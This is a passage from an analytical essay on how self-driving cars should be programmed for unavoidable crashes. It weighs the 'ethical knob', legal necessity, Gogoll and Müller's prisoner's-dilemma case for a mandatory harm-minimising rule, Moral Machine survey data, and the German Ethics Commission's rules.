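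That conclusion seems too quick. People can decide in advance to respect the difference between killing and letting die. A hospital that resolves never to take organs from healthy visitors knows that some patients will die as a result, but it does not kill them. A regulator could likewise require that cars never steer at someone who would otherwise be safe. The rule might be a bad one, but writing it in advance would not make it incoherent.

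### Would necessity cover a choice made months earlier?

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has used the legal doctrine of necessity as a guide to how cars should be programmed. According to Contissa and colleagues, he argues that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, so he rejects programming cars simply to minimise deaths.

English case law gives him some support. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a companion, although they had expected all of them to starve otherwise. In *Re A*, the Court of Appeal did allow doctors to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill one of them. But the weaker twin would have died soon anyway, her dependence on her sister threatened her sister's life, and the judges heard the evidence and gave permission beforehand.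 None of this is true of a pedestrian whom a car hits to protect its passenger.

Santoni de Sio hoped that the law could lead people who disagree about morality to agree on how to program cars. Keeling objects in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that Santoni de Sio's answer does not achieve this. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, might refuse to accept it. If she thinks one death is better than five, judges' reluctance to say so is unlikely to change her mind. Existing law is still useful for predicting what would happen to a user in court, even if it cannot settle what the law ought to be.

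Whether necessity would protect the user depends partly on whether it is an excuse or a justification. An excuse leaves the act wrong but spares the person, usually because of the pressure she was under. During the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster in 1987, passengers forced a man off a rope ladder because he was blocking the way to safety. Few of us would want to punish people for acting under that pressure. A user who chose an egoistic setting in a showroom was not under such pressure and had months to change the setting.

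Contissa and colleagues could answer that the danger is real by the time of the crash, but the user does nothing then and may even be asleep. She acted earlier, when she set the knob, and she was not in danger at that point. Contissa and colleagues rely on the earlier moment when they say that she cannot claim merely to have let people die, and on the later one when they say that she can plead necessity. A court might accept both, since she gave the car an instruction for exactly this kind of emergency, but it would be extending the necessity defence rather than just applying it to a new machine.

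A justification, unlike an excuse, makes the act lawful, and it does not require panic. The doctors in *Re A* acted calmly. But a justification is usually harder to obtain when lives are at stake on both sides. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code, for example, requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the one harmed. German lawyers generally hold that one life cannot outweigh another and that nobody may add lives together. On that view, a passenger whose brakes have failed could not lawfully have her car mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save herself. The same principle is also a problem for the knob's rule that the car should minimise deaths when only third parties are at risk.

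The knob also ignores how people came to be in danger, which courts may care about. It considers how many people are at risk and how likely they are to die, but a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as one who has run into the road against a red light. German law more readily allows people to defend themselves against someone who caused the danger than to shift the danger onto someone uninvolved.

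The distinction between excuse and justification also matters to the manufacturer. Other people may generally help with a justified act, because it is lawful, but an excuse usually covers only the person under pressure. If necessity only excuses the user, the company that built an egoistic mode for her may have helped her do something unlawful. Its liability would then be greater than Contissa and colleagues suggest.

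Even on their own analysis, the necessity defence works best when the person who chose the setting is in the car. A taxi company that sets the knob for its whole fleet is in no more danger than a programmer, and neither is a father who stays at home while his daughter borrows the car. The father might have a better claim than the company, since necessity can cover people who act to protect close relatives. Letting the owner decide would therefore not always secure the defence.

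A statute might protect a programmer better than the owner's setting would. If the law required manufacturers to program cars a certain way, a programmer who complied would not have to plead necessity.

### Insurance

Necessity may protect the user from punishment, but Contissa and colleagues note that she could still have to compensate the victims. Because a selfish setting increases the risk to third parties, they expect insurers to charge more for it or offer more limited cover. Higher premiums seem better, because if limited cover meant smaller payouts, the victims of selfish users might find it harder to get compensation than other victims.

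The extra premium may not be large. The setting affects what the car does only when a crash is unavoidable, passengers and third parties are both at risk, and their risks are close enough for the weight to matter. If such crashes are very rare, an insurer who charges only for expected claims may add very little. The insurer would also need to know the setting at the time of each crash, since the user could change it between trips. An altruistic user might not get much of a discount if the same policy covered injuries to her passengers.

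In their slides, Contissa and colleagues give preliminary results from a simulation of how costs of this sort might affect people's choices. They based it on a public goods game, in which players secretly decide how much money to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the money in the pot and divides it equally among all the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping her own money. In the simulation, players contributed altruism instead of money, and the public good was something like road safety.

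The simulation ran 1,000 cars for 1,000 rounds. Each car started with a random knob position and changed it with experience. Individual choices carried a cost, which could stand for an insurance premium, a fine or a guilty conscience. When the cost was low, the cars quickly became egoistic on average, and when it was high they became altruistic. At a medium cost they took longer to settle.

This suggests that a regulator could make selfish settings expensive instead of restricting the knob. But the researchers had designed the simulated cars to respond to costs, and the slides give no dollar figure for a "high" cost. Rich users might also just pay it.

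### A knob that sets itself

In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020), the car learns its own knob position from simulated collisions, aiming for a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values. According to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, cartabinaria's student notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the designers, the knob now shows the car's own assessment of how much the lives at risk should count, rather than the passenger's moral attitude. The attitude the passenger selected is one input, along with factors such as the number of pedestrians and how badly a collision might hurt people inside and outside the car.

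Each simulated car has a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers determine how it responds to a situation. The designers train the networks with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, instead of the usual method of correcting errors step by step. The cars behave randomly at first, and the algorithm makes each new generation of networks from those of the cars that scored best.

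The score compares a car with the rest of the population. According to cartabinaria, a car earns a reward if it swerves where the average car would go straight, because it has done more than average to reduce the risk of deaths. It gets a penalty if it goes straight where the average car would swerve. This seems to push cars towards altruism, but it makes the standard depend on what other cars do. The same swerve, with the same danger to the pedestrian, earns a reward in a selfish population but may earn none in an altruistic one.

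Later work has moved further from settings chosen by the individual owner. *The Ethical Decision Head* trains part of a car's software on human feedback, which need not come from the people who ride in the car. The training first used a utilitarian rule of minimising casualties, then a Kantian rule against using people merely as instruments. One rule was easier to learn than the other.

A self-setting knob might well produce better settings than many users would choose, but it loses much of the legal advantage that Contissa and colleagues claimed for the original. The passenger no longer chooses the final weight. Much of that choice belongs to the people who designed the scoring, whose lives are not in danger, so it is harder to treat the car's behaviour as the passenger's attempt to save herself.

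## The case for one rule in every car

In 2016, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the law should require the same ethics setting in every self-driving car, one that minimises harm to all the people affected. They accept that liberal societies usually let people follow their own moral views, as they do with religion, but think crashes are different because each owner's choice changes other people's chances of dying. They expect that most owners, if free to choose, would protect themselves, and that this would leave everyone worse off, including the people who chose selfishly.

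Gogoll and Müller defend the rule on contractarian grounds, arguing that people with different moral views would all have reason to agree to it. Their argument does not depend on utilitarianism being true. If they are right, even an owner who cares only about her own survival should want the mandate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but they all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. Gogoll and Müller think that personal settings would put road users in this position. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of seminar slides on their paper, outlines their example. Two people are travelling in one car and one in another, and each of the three is equally likely to be in any of the seats. The cars are about to crash, and everyone in one of them must die.

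If both cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants and either car is equally likely to determine the outcome, one person dies half the time and two people die the other half, so the expected toll is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 deaths. Each person's risk of dying is the toll divided by the three people involved, which is 1/3 under the harm-minimising rule and 1/2 when each car protects its own occupants.

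Suppose one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, chooses the setting for whichever car she is in. If everyone minimises harm, she dies only if she is alone, so her risk is 1/3. If only she switches to a selfish setting, her car saves her whenever it determines the outcome. The other car determines the outcome half the time and kills her only if she is alone, so her risk falls to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

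If the others choose selfish settings, their car kills her whenever it determines the outcome, which is half the time. If she chooses a selfish setting too, she is safe the other half, so her risk of death is 1/2. If she chooses a harm-minimising setting, she also dies when her own car determines the outcome and she is alone in it. This adds 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and raises her risk to 2/3.

| Johanna's setting | Her risk if the others minimise harm | Her risk if the others protect themselves |
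|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Being selfish cuts Johanna's risk by 1/6 in both columns. The same is true of the other two people, so if all three reason this way, each ends up with a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they could have had.

Promises between owners to minimise harm would not help much, because nobody can see what setting another car is using. In some repeated games, players learn to cooperate because they can punish people who cheat, but strangers on a road rarely meet twice, and a fatal crash leaves the victim no chance to retaliate. Gogoll and Müller also doubt that carmakers could agree on a standard, because there are many carmakers around the world and they would be agreeing to sell something their customers did not want. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to set the standard.

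It's less clear that the state must impose a single rule. It could cap the ethical knob at equal weight for passengers and people outside, or make selfish settings expensive, as in the simulation by Contissa and colleagues. Neither policy would match the mandate exactly, because an altruist's car would still kill two people inside it to save one outside. But the prisoner's dilemma is mainly an argument against selfish settings, and a state could act on it without giving everyone the same setting.

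### How many lives the rule would save

The harm-minimising rule saves lives in the example because the cars carry different numbers of people. If each car had one occupant, one person would die whatever the settings, and each would have a risk of 1/2 whether both cars had selfish settings or both chose at random. An owner could still lower their own risk by choosing a selfish setting when the other had not, but only by raising the other's. The rule can also save lives when the cars carry equal numbers of people but the risks differ, for instance if one driver would almost certainly die and the other would probably survive.

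The rule also saves fewer lives if some people would have minimised harm anyway. A selfish setting causes an extra death only when the car with one person in it determines the outcome. If a share *s* of users are selfish, the expected number of deaths is 1 + *s*/2, which is 1.5 if everyone is selfish and 1.1 if one user in five is.

The evidence is mixed on how many people would choose a selfish setting. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people prefer to ride in a car that protects its passengers. This supports Gogoll and Müller, although preferring such a car is not quite the same as choosing that setting. Other studies suggest that people are less selfish. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) describes four experiments in which people programmed their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most saved the pedestrians,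 though their choices depended on how much risk they thought each side faced. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey about everyday traffic, in which people were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey by Sui of 460 people, who were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others but also reluctant to sacrifice five people for one pedestrian. They liked a hybrid design that would minimise deaths when only pedestrians were in danger and limit how far passengers had to sacrifice themselves.

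The people in these studies were in no danger, so they risked nothing by being generous. An owner choosing a setting for her family might well be more selfish. Many owners would probably put themselves first, and many would not.

A mixture of this kind weakens Gogoll and Müller's prediction but not necessarily their case for a mandate. Someone who minimises harm while everyone else is selfish has a risk of 2/3, the highest in the table, and a mandate would halve it. Generous owners therefore have more to gain from a mandate than selfish ones do. Without a mandate, some might stop being generous once they learned what others had chosen.

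But all of these figures are risks in a crash where somebody has to die. If a person had one chance in a million of ever being in such a crash, cutting her risk of dying in it from 1/2 to 1/3 would lower her overall risk of death by one in six million. She might reasonably value a say over her car's ethics more than that. A government responsible for a hundred million people might reasonably disagree, because it would expect the same change to save about 17 lives.

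### People who are not equally placed

The argument also requires that people do not know which car they will be in when the crash happens. Johanna has a 2/3 chance of being in the fuller car, so a rule that favours the fuller car is good for her on balance. But if a woman who always drives to work alone crashes with a car carrying two people, she is certain to die under the harm-minimising rule, whereas she has an even chance of surviving if each car puts its own occupants first. The rule reduces a person's risk in these crashes only if she would be in the fuller car more than half the time. The lone commuter could still accept the rule for the sake of other people, but Gogoll and Müller claimed that it would be good for her too.

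Gogoll and Müller note that their rule might encourage people to share cars, since a fuller car would be safer. They think this would be good for the environment. They also consider whether people might pay others to ride along for protection, but find that highly unlikely.

People in ordinary cars are not in Johanna's position either, because their cars have no ethics setting. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines how the way self-driving cars are programmed could systematically change the kinds and amounts of risk that different groups face, including people in human-driven vehicles. If self-driving cars are expensive at first, the people who can choose a setting will tend to be richer than the people who can't. A rich owner who chose a selfish setting would have little reason to worry about meeting another selfish car while most people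 still drove themselves.

Pedestrians fit the game least well. Suppose one person is in a car and two are on foot, and either the passenger or both pedestrians must die. The car always determines the outcome, so two people die if it protects its passenger and one dies if it minimises harm. For someone equally likely to be any of the three, the mandate cuts the risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, twice the improvement in the original example.

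Some people are on foot more often than others. Someone who always rides would survive in a selfish car but die under the rule, and the reverse is true of someone who always walks. Because the rule doesn't benefit them both, they have a conflict of interests, not a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether the people "affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles, but it is hard to see how a fair rule could leave pedestrians out.

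Another good argument for restricting passengers' choices still applies in these cases. John Stuart Mill thought a state could limit someone's freedom to prevent harm to others, even if the limit did her no good. On this view, a passenger who always rides might be worse off under a mandate and still have no right to object. Mill's principle doesn't settle how much she should give up. Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, objects that simply counting lives ignores relevant differences between passengers and pedestrians.

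### Two makers with equally safe cars

One can argue for regulation on grounds of fairness without relying on a prisoner's dilemma. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, consider two makers whose cars both prevent 80 per cent of deaths but divide the remaining deaths differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, give figures for a case like this. If conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, one program might reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

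Compared with conventional cars, both programs reduce total deaths from 100 to 20. The first cuts passenger deaths by 81 per cent and cyclist deaths by 75 per cent. The second cuts passenger deaths by almost 99 per cent but cyclist deaths by only 5 per cent. Buyers who thought only of themselves would choose the second, so a maker who wanted to sell cars would have a strong reason to offer it.

A car could produce such differences without facing a trolley problem. Awad and colleagues imagine a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. If it moves away from the truck, its passenger is a little safer and the cyclist is in a little more danger. Nobody would notice the difference on one trip, but over millions of miles it could determine who dies.

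In one respect, this is a better reason for regulation than the example with Johanna, because every maker has to decide where in the lane its cars should drive. But it also shows that Gogoll and Müller's rule is incomplete. Both programs leave 20 people dead, so a regulator who wanted only to minimise deaths would have no reason to prefer either. To prefer the first, she must care how the deaths are distributed. She might accept 21 deaths if they were divided more fairly, and then she would no longer be minimising harm.

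Many regulators banned bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan cite this precedent in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* and ask whether regulators should do the same with software if one car kills two pedestrians for every passenger and another kills seven.

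The ratio of pedestrian deaths to passenger deaths would be a poor test on its own. If a maker fitted better airbags, fewer of its passengers would die and the ratio would get worse, although pedestrians would be in no more danger. A fleet of city taxis would also tend to have a worse ratio than a fleet of motorway trucks, because it would meet far more pedestrians. The regulator would have to ask whether the maker could have protected pedestrians better, and how much more risk that would have meant for its passengers. That was easy to answer for bull bars, which a maker could just leave off, but almost any choice of lane position makes someone a little less safe, so the regulator has to decide how to divide the risk fairly.

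### What the public would put in the rule

If the state is to write a single rule, someone must decide what it contains. Even a rule to minimise harm leaves open whether a person's age should affect how much her life counts, a question Gogoll and Müller raise but do not answer. Surveys are one way to find out what people would accept.

The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, an experimental website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Awad, one of its designers, gives a typical scenario in *Your (future) car's moral compass*. A car's brakes fail as it approaches two doctors and their dog, and it can spare them only by hitting a barrier and killing its passenger, a female athlete. Each visitor judged 13 such dilemmas. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million participants in 233 countries and territories, according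 to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024).

The scenarios varied in nine ways, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. They measured each effect as the probability of sparing a character with the feature minus the probability of sparing one with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. A result of zero would mean that the feature made no difference.

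| Whom participants tended to spare | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Younger people over older people | 0.49 |
| People obeying the law over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| People whom the car would hit only by swerving | 0.06 |

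The figure for pedestrians and passengers is the most relevant to the choice between personal and mandatory settings, and it is one of the smallest. If only one side can survive, a difference of 0.10 means people spared the pedestrians about 55 per cent of the time and the passengers about 45 per cent. A regulator would learn very little from this about how the public wants risk divided between the two groups.

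The researchers also sorted countries into three clusters by their answers. The Western cluster included North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster many Far Eastern countries, and the Southern cluster Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than people elsewhere. People in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare characters of high status. The researchers concluded that policymakers should at least know about such differences. If they are right, "one rule in every car" may have to mean one rule per country, and a car might have to switch rules when it crosses a border.

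### Should anyone use these answers?

Some researchers have proposed using the combined answers to decide how cars behave. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) call this a democratic variant of the idea that we should work out the right answer to a trolley case and program cars to follow it. The philosopher John Harris called the whole project useless and compared it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer.

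Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, want policy experts to regulate these trade-offs rather than voters in a referendum. But they think the experts should know what the public wants, either to break a tie when the experts disagree or to prepare for the trouble an unpopular rule would cause. That seems a sensible use of the data, though it means the Moral Machine's results cannot determine a mandatory setting on their own.

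A more damaging criticism is that the website may have created some of the preferences it recorded, because visitors had to choose one side and could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. Paulo and colleagues report that when the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered 2,352 people in the United States and Britain only two options, 96 per cent preferred to save children over elderly people. With a third option of treating both equally, 77 per cent chose equality and just 22 per cent favoured the children.

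The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because equality was the only option that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study of 843 Americans. In that study, 39 per cent favoured the young and 61 per cent wanted equal treatment, but 82 per cent still wanted to save more lives. The results therefore give fairly strong support to a rule that counts lives, but not to one that favours the young.

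In reply, the Moral Machine researchers pointed to an optional part of the site where participants could use sliders to correct the preferences their choices implied, and could choose a neutral middle position. More than 585,000 people had this option and nearly all of them moved at least one slider, but their strong preferences, including the one for the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may not have wanted to contradict choices they had just made. They also note that "equality" is ambiguous. It could mean ignoring personal features and staying in the lane, or tossing a coin, and many people who wanted equal treatment might object to a coin toss that killed five people instead of one.

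Even an accurate poll could lead a regulator to a bad rule. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70 per cent of people are elderly and the majority votes to save the elderly first. They think majorities should have a large role in public morality, but not when voting against an identifiable minority. The preference for people of high status raises the same worry. Gogoll and Müller's approach has an advantage here because it is based on what each person could agree to without knowing who she will be in the crash. Few people would accept a rule favouring executives over cleaners if they might turn out to be the cleaner.

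### What the experts would put in it

Experts would not agree on a single answer either. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 people who work on self-driving cars or related systems. Of these, 33 had direct experience of developing the cars and three worked for regulators. In one scenario, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers did not describe the pedestrians and asked what the experts would want to know. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details, for example by adding people or saying that someone was pregnant, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

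Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, including one who thought it safer to steer towards a single person because a group is harder to predict. Ten stressed the rules of the road, and some of them would have kept the car off the pavement even if several passengers died. Ten mentioned responsibility. In the boulder case, eight experts would not let the car hit the pedestrian no matter how the interviewers changed the details, because the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had chosen to take the risk of travelling.

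Five experts cared about character, including one who would save a single delightful person over five serial killers. Three wanted the car to protect its occupants whatever happened. One of the three said he had heard the same view from several companies.

An expert could give more than one reason, so these numbers can't be read as votes. Because the interviewers adapted their questions to each person's answers, Milford and colleagues cannot say which principle mattered most. Nearly all the experts worked in Western countries. Still, they clearly disagreed, and many were not very sure of their views. Only 13 of the 46 kept their answers to both scenarios under what the researchers describe as gentle probing. Eight changed both answers, 11 wavered without committing to a new view, and six avoided the question.

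A regulator who asked the people building the cars what the rule should be would hear several incompatible answers. She might do better to ask them which rules a car could follow, since they know more about that than the rest of us.

### Imposing a rule that people disagree about

States often set one rule for everyone on questions where people disagree. Bracanović gives the example of a law that stops him from driving at 200 km/h through a city centre, even if he wants to. People disagree about how much speed is worth how much danger, but nobody proposes that each driver should set a personal speed limit. Someone who wants personal crash settings could argue that the state shouldn't choose for everyone when neither the public nor the experts can agree, but the same argument would apply to speed limits.

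Paulo and colleagues argue that in a constitutional democracy almost any preference with majority support can become law, as long as it does not violate fundamental rights. Lawmakers do not first have to prove that it is morally correct. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think that asking for the morally correct setting confuses a moral question with a political one. If a passenger is late for a meeting and could pay to override some of her car's safety features, whether she should is a moral question for her. Whether the law should allow anyone to do it is a political question about what a community wants from its roads, and people can settle it together without agreeing about morality.

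This reply shows that a state may impose a rule, but not that it should. A community may want both safe roads and freedom of conscience, and disagree about which matters more. In practice, lawmakers may prefer to avoid the subject. Germany passed a pioneering law on self-driving cars in 2021, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

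The comparison with speed limits also has a weakness. A speed limit stops a driver from doing something she wants to do, but it doesn't make her do anything she thinks is wrong. A harm-minimising rule would sometimes make her car steer at a bystander who would otherwise have been safe, which she may see as killing an innocent person. Some countries let doctors with moral objections refuse to perform abortions, usually on the understanding that another doctor will do it. No such arrangement is possible in a crash, because if her car doesn't swerve, the people in front of it die.

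This objection is much weaker against rules about everyday driving. A law requiring cars to leave a cyclist more room would move some of the danger from the cyclist to the passenger, but it would not make anyone's car aim at a bystander.

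## The case for no ranking of lives, and what the law requires

If it is wrong for the state to make a car steer at a bystander, it may be wrong for an owner to do it too. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović concludes that cars should contain no rule for choosing one human life over another. He weighs personal settings, a mandatory setting and no settings, and argues that any setting would do serious moral damage. He accepts that more people would die without settings than under a mandatory one.

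### Against personal and mandatory settings

Bracanović assumes that most personal settings would be selfish and that a mandatory setting would save as many people as possible. He judges each kind of setting by utilitarianism and by deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best result.

A selfish setting does badly by both Kantian and utilitarian standards. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means, which roughly rules out using people in ways they would not agree to. A customer who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver to get dinner, and the driver uses the customer to earn wages, but both consent. The customer can't assume that the driver would also consent to being run over to keep the customer's car from hitting the back of a truck. Utilitarians would object that a selfish setting favors its owner and would increase the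 number of deaths if most people had one.

A mandatory setting takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual and gives it to the state. Bracanović also thinks the state would use the people it sacrificed merely as means. He imagines freezing time just before a crash so that a committee of ethicists can decide whom the car should hit. The committee would wrong the people in danger in the same way if it didn't consult them, so the objection applies even when humans make the decision. He thinks a referendum wouldn't help either, because a majority can vote for something immoral.

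The Kantian argument seems weaker than he suggests. His clearest example of using someone merely as a means is a plane-crash survivor on a desert island who kills and eats another survivor. The killer needs the victim's body. But when a car swerves around a truck and hits a pedestrian, its passenger would have been just as safe if the pavement had been empty. Hitting the pedestrian may still be a serious wrong, but it is odd to call that using him as a means.

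The case against personal settings also works only if those settings are selfish or prejudiced. Banning an altruistic setting for someone who travels alone would override her autonomy, and Bracanović objects to the mandate partly because it does the same.

### The survival lottery

Bracanović argues that even utilitarians have reason to reject a rule that saves the most lives, because they already reject similar schemes. One is the "survival lottery", which John Harris, the Moral Machine's critic, described in 1975. Whenever doctors could save two or more dying patients with transplants but had no organs, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and the doctors would kill that person for the organs. Utilitarians can object that the public's terror would outweigh the lives saved.

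Bracanović also says that a mandatory setting would kill people through bad luck, because they crossed a particular street at a particular moment and were outnumbered. He thinks the fear of being sacrificed might be worse than in a hospital, since a healthy visitor would rarely match several dying patients as an organ donor, but most of us are near traffic every day.

The analogy does cause trouble for the argument that the mandate is justified because it lowers everybody's risk. If one healthy person's organs would save two dying patients, someone equally likely to be any of the three has a 2/3 risk of death without the lottery and a 1/3 risk with it. The figures are the same for a crash in which a car must kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger. Anyone who defends the mandate only on this ground has to explain why they don't want the lottery too.

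There are good reasons to treat the lottery and the car differently. The doctors need the victim's organs, while the car doesn't need anybody's body. The lottery can also select people who are safe at home, whereas the car is already about to kill someone nearby. But a passer-by on the pavement is also safe until the car turns towards him, so the analogy is strongest when a car would swerve at a bystander, and much weaker when everyone at risk is already in its path.

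It is less clear that people would be terrified. Bracanović says his comparison is conceptual and not an attempt to measure psychological effects, but utilitarians can count only fear that people would actually feel. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that the people they surveyed liked the idea of cars that minimise deaths, which suggests that the idea did not terrify them. Almost everyone is exposed to traffic, but forced choices between victims seem to be rare.

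If the car had no crash-priority setting and simply braked, bad luck would also determine who died, because the victims would be people who happened to be in front of it.

The fear is more plausible for what Bracanović calls MES 2.0, a mandatory setting that considers people's health, age, profession, number of children and criminal record. The public would have good reason to distrust state software that held this information and whose decisions could not be explained. But a government could ban the use of personal characteristics and still let cars count people.

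### How many lives is the principle worth?

Bracanović ranks a mandatory setting first for saving lives, no settings second and selfish settings last. He tests whether his principles justify the extra deaths by supposing that cars without settings would eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths and that settings would eliminate the remaining 20 per cent. He would still choose cars without settings. Kirchmair puts road deaths in the United States in 2021 at about 43,000, and 20 per cent of that is 8,600 people a year. That would be a lot of deaths to accept to avoid a rule that most people say they approve of.

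But no ethics setting could save that many people. Bracanović adapts his figures from the example of the two makers, whose cars differed in who died but not in how many. A setting can't save everyone in a crash where somebody has to die, and it can't help if the sensors never detect the pedestrian. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of those 8,600 deaths came from a forced choice and counting people would prevent half of them, a mandatory setting would save 43 people a year. This smaller number makes the position easier to defend, though the public also has less to fear if forced choices are that rare.

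Bracanović points out that we already refuse to save lives in certain ways, such as paying ransoms or torturing kidnappers. Ransoms are a poor example, because governments often refuse to pay them in order to deter kidnapping, which may save lives overall. Torture is a better example, because many people would ban it even where it worked. Steering towards one person instead of five doesn't seem much like torture, but those who find the two similar will probably agree with Bracanović however many lives it would save.

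### A car without a rule still puts someone at risk

Bracanović does not say what his car would do if it were about to hit someone. Kirchmair considers a car heading for five people that could turn and kill one person instead. If the law forbids it to turn, the five die. If the car chooses at random, more people die over many such crashes than if it always spared the larger group. If the law requires nothing, private companies decide what the car does. Each of these policies distributes the risk differently, and a car with "no setting" must follow one of them.

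A defender could reply that software that tries to stop is morally different from software that compares possible victims and picks one, and this seems right. A speed limit also affects who gets hurt, but nobody thinks it selects victims. Still, once engineers know their cars will usually hit whoever is in the lane, they need a better reason for the policy than the absence of a rule.

A ban on ranking lives would also bind every owner. Like Gogoll and Müller's proposal, it would set one rule for all cars instead of letting owners choose, and it differs only in what that rule is.

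### Letting traffic law decide

Engineers at Ford and Stanford University have proposed a rule that does not rank people. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that developers can find most of what they need in existing law. Road users owe each other a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to injure one another. The law also allows for emergencies. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), a court said that drivers may leave their lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

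Under the proposal, the car must uphold its duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it should avoid collisions, breaking a traffic rule only if it has no lawful way to avoid one.

D'Amato and colleagues turn these principles into distances around the car. Its planning software typically looks about ten seconds ahead and tries to keep everyone outside a "duty of care envelope". This is the smallest distance that counts as reasonable care, and it depends on factors such as speed and the condition of the road. A smaller "collision envelope" marks where the car would hit something. Anyone who comes too close, or who the software predicts will, is an "imminent hazard". The car should try to avoid hitting that person, but it may not bring anyone else inside the duty of care envelope to do so.

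Suppose a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road and a self-driving car cannot stop in time. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line, goes around the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian at a lower speed. The software doesn't need to count people or predict who would survive.

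The proposal is less neutral than it looks. D'Amato and colleagues say that a car facing one imminent collision will not intentionally create another to avoid it. Taken literally, this means a car would never hit a wall to spare a pedestrian, or even five. The passenger would be as safe as with the egoistic setting on the ethical knob, although nothing in the software explicitly puts passengers first. The pedestrians would bear the danger even if the car's own mistake had caused the emergency.

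The rule is also strict about small risks, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however minor. Suppose that passing a pedestrian would bring the car slightly too close to an oncoming van, with a 1 per cent chance of scraping it, while braking would almost certainly kill the pedestrian. The car would have to brake, though most of us would want it to pass. Engineers could make the envelope smaller, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious one could leave a car unable to escape. But someone would then have to decide how much risk to the van driver was reasonable, which means weighing one person's risk against another's.

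If two people are already too close and the car can avoid only one of them, the duty of care does not determine which one it should avoid. D'Amato and colleagues expect all such emergencies to be extremely rare, and they cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken's view that legal and ethical requirements on the road almost completely coincide. That view may be too optimistic about ordinary driving. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that automated vehicles increasingly meet situations where people's interests conflict and no action is clearly best. Traffic law often requires a car to be "reasonable" in these situations, and an engineer has to express that requirement as a number.

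### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016, before most countries had considered these questions, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, including some on unavoidable crashes.

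Under rule 7, cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 bans any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, or trading one person's life for the lives of others. People who create risks by travelling must not sacrifice people who are not involved. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under rule 9.

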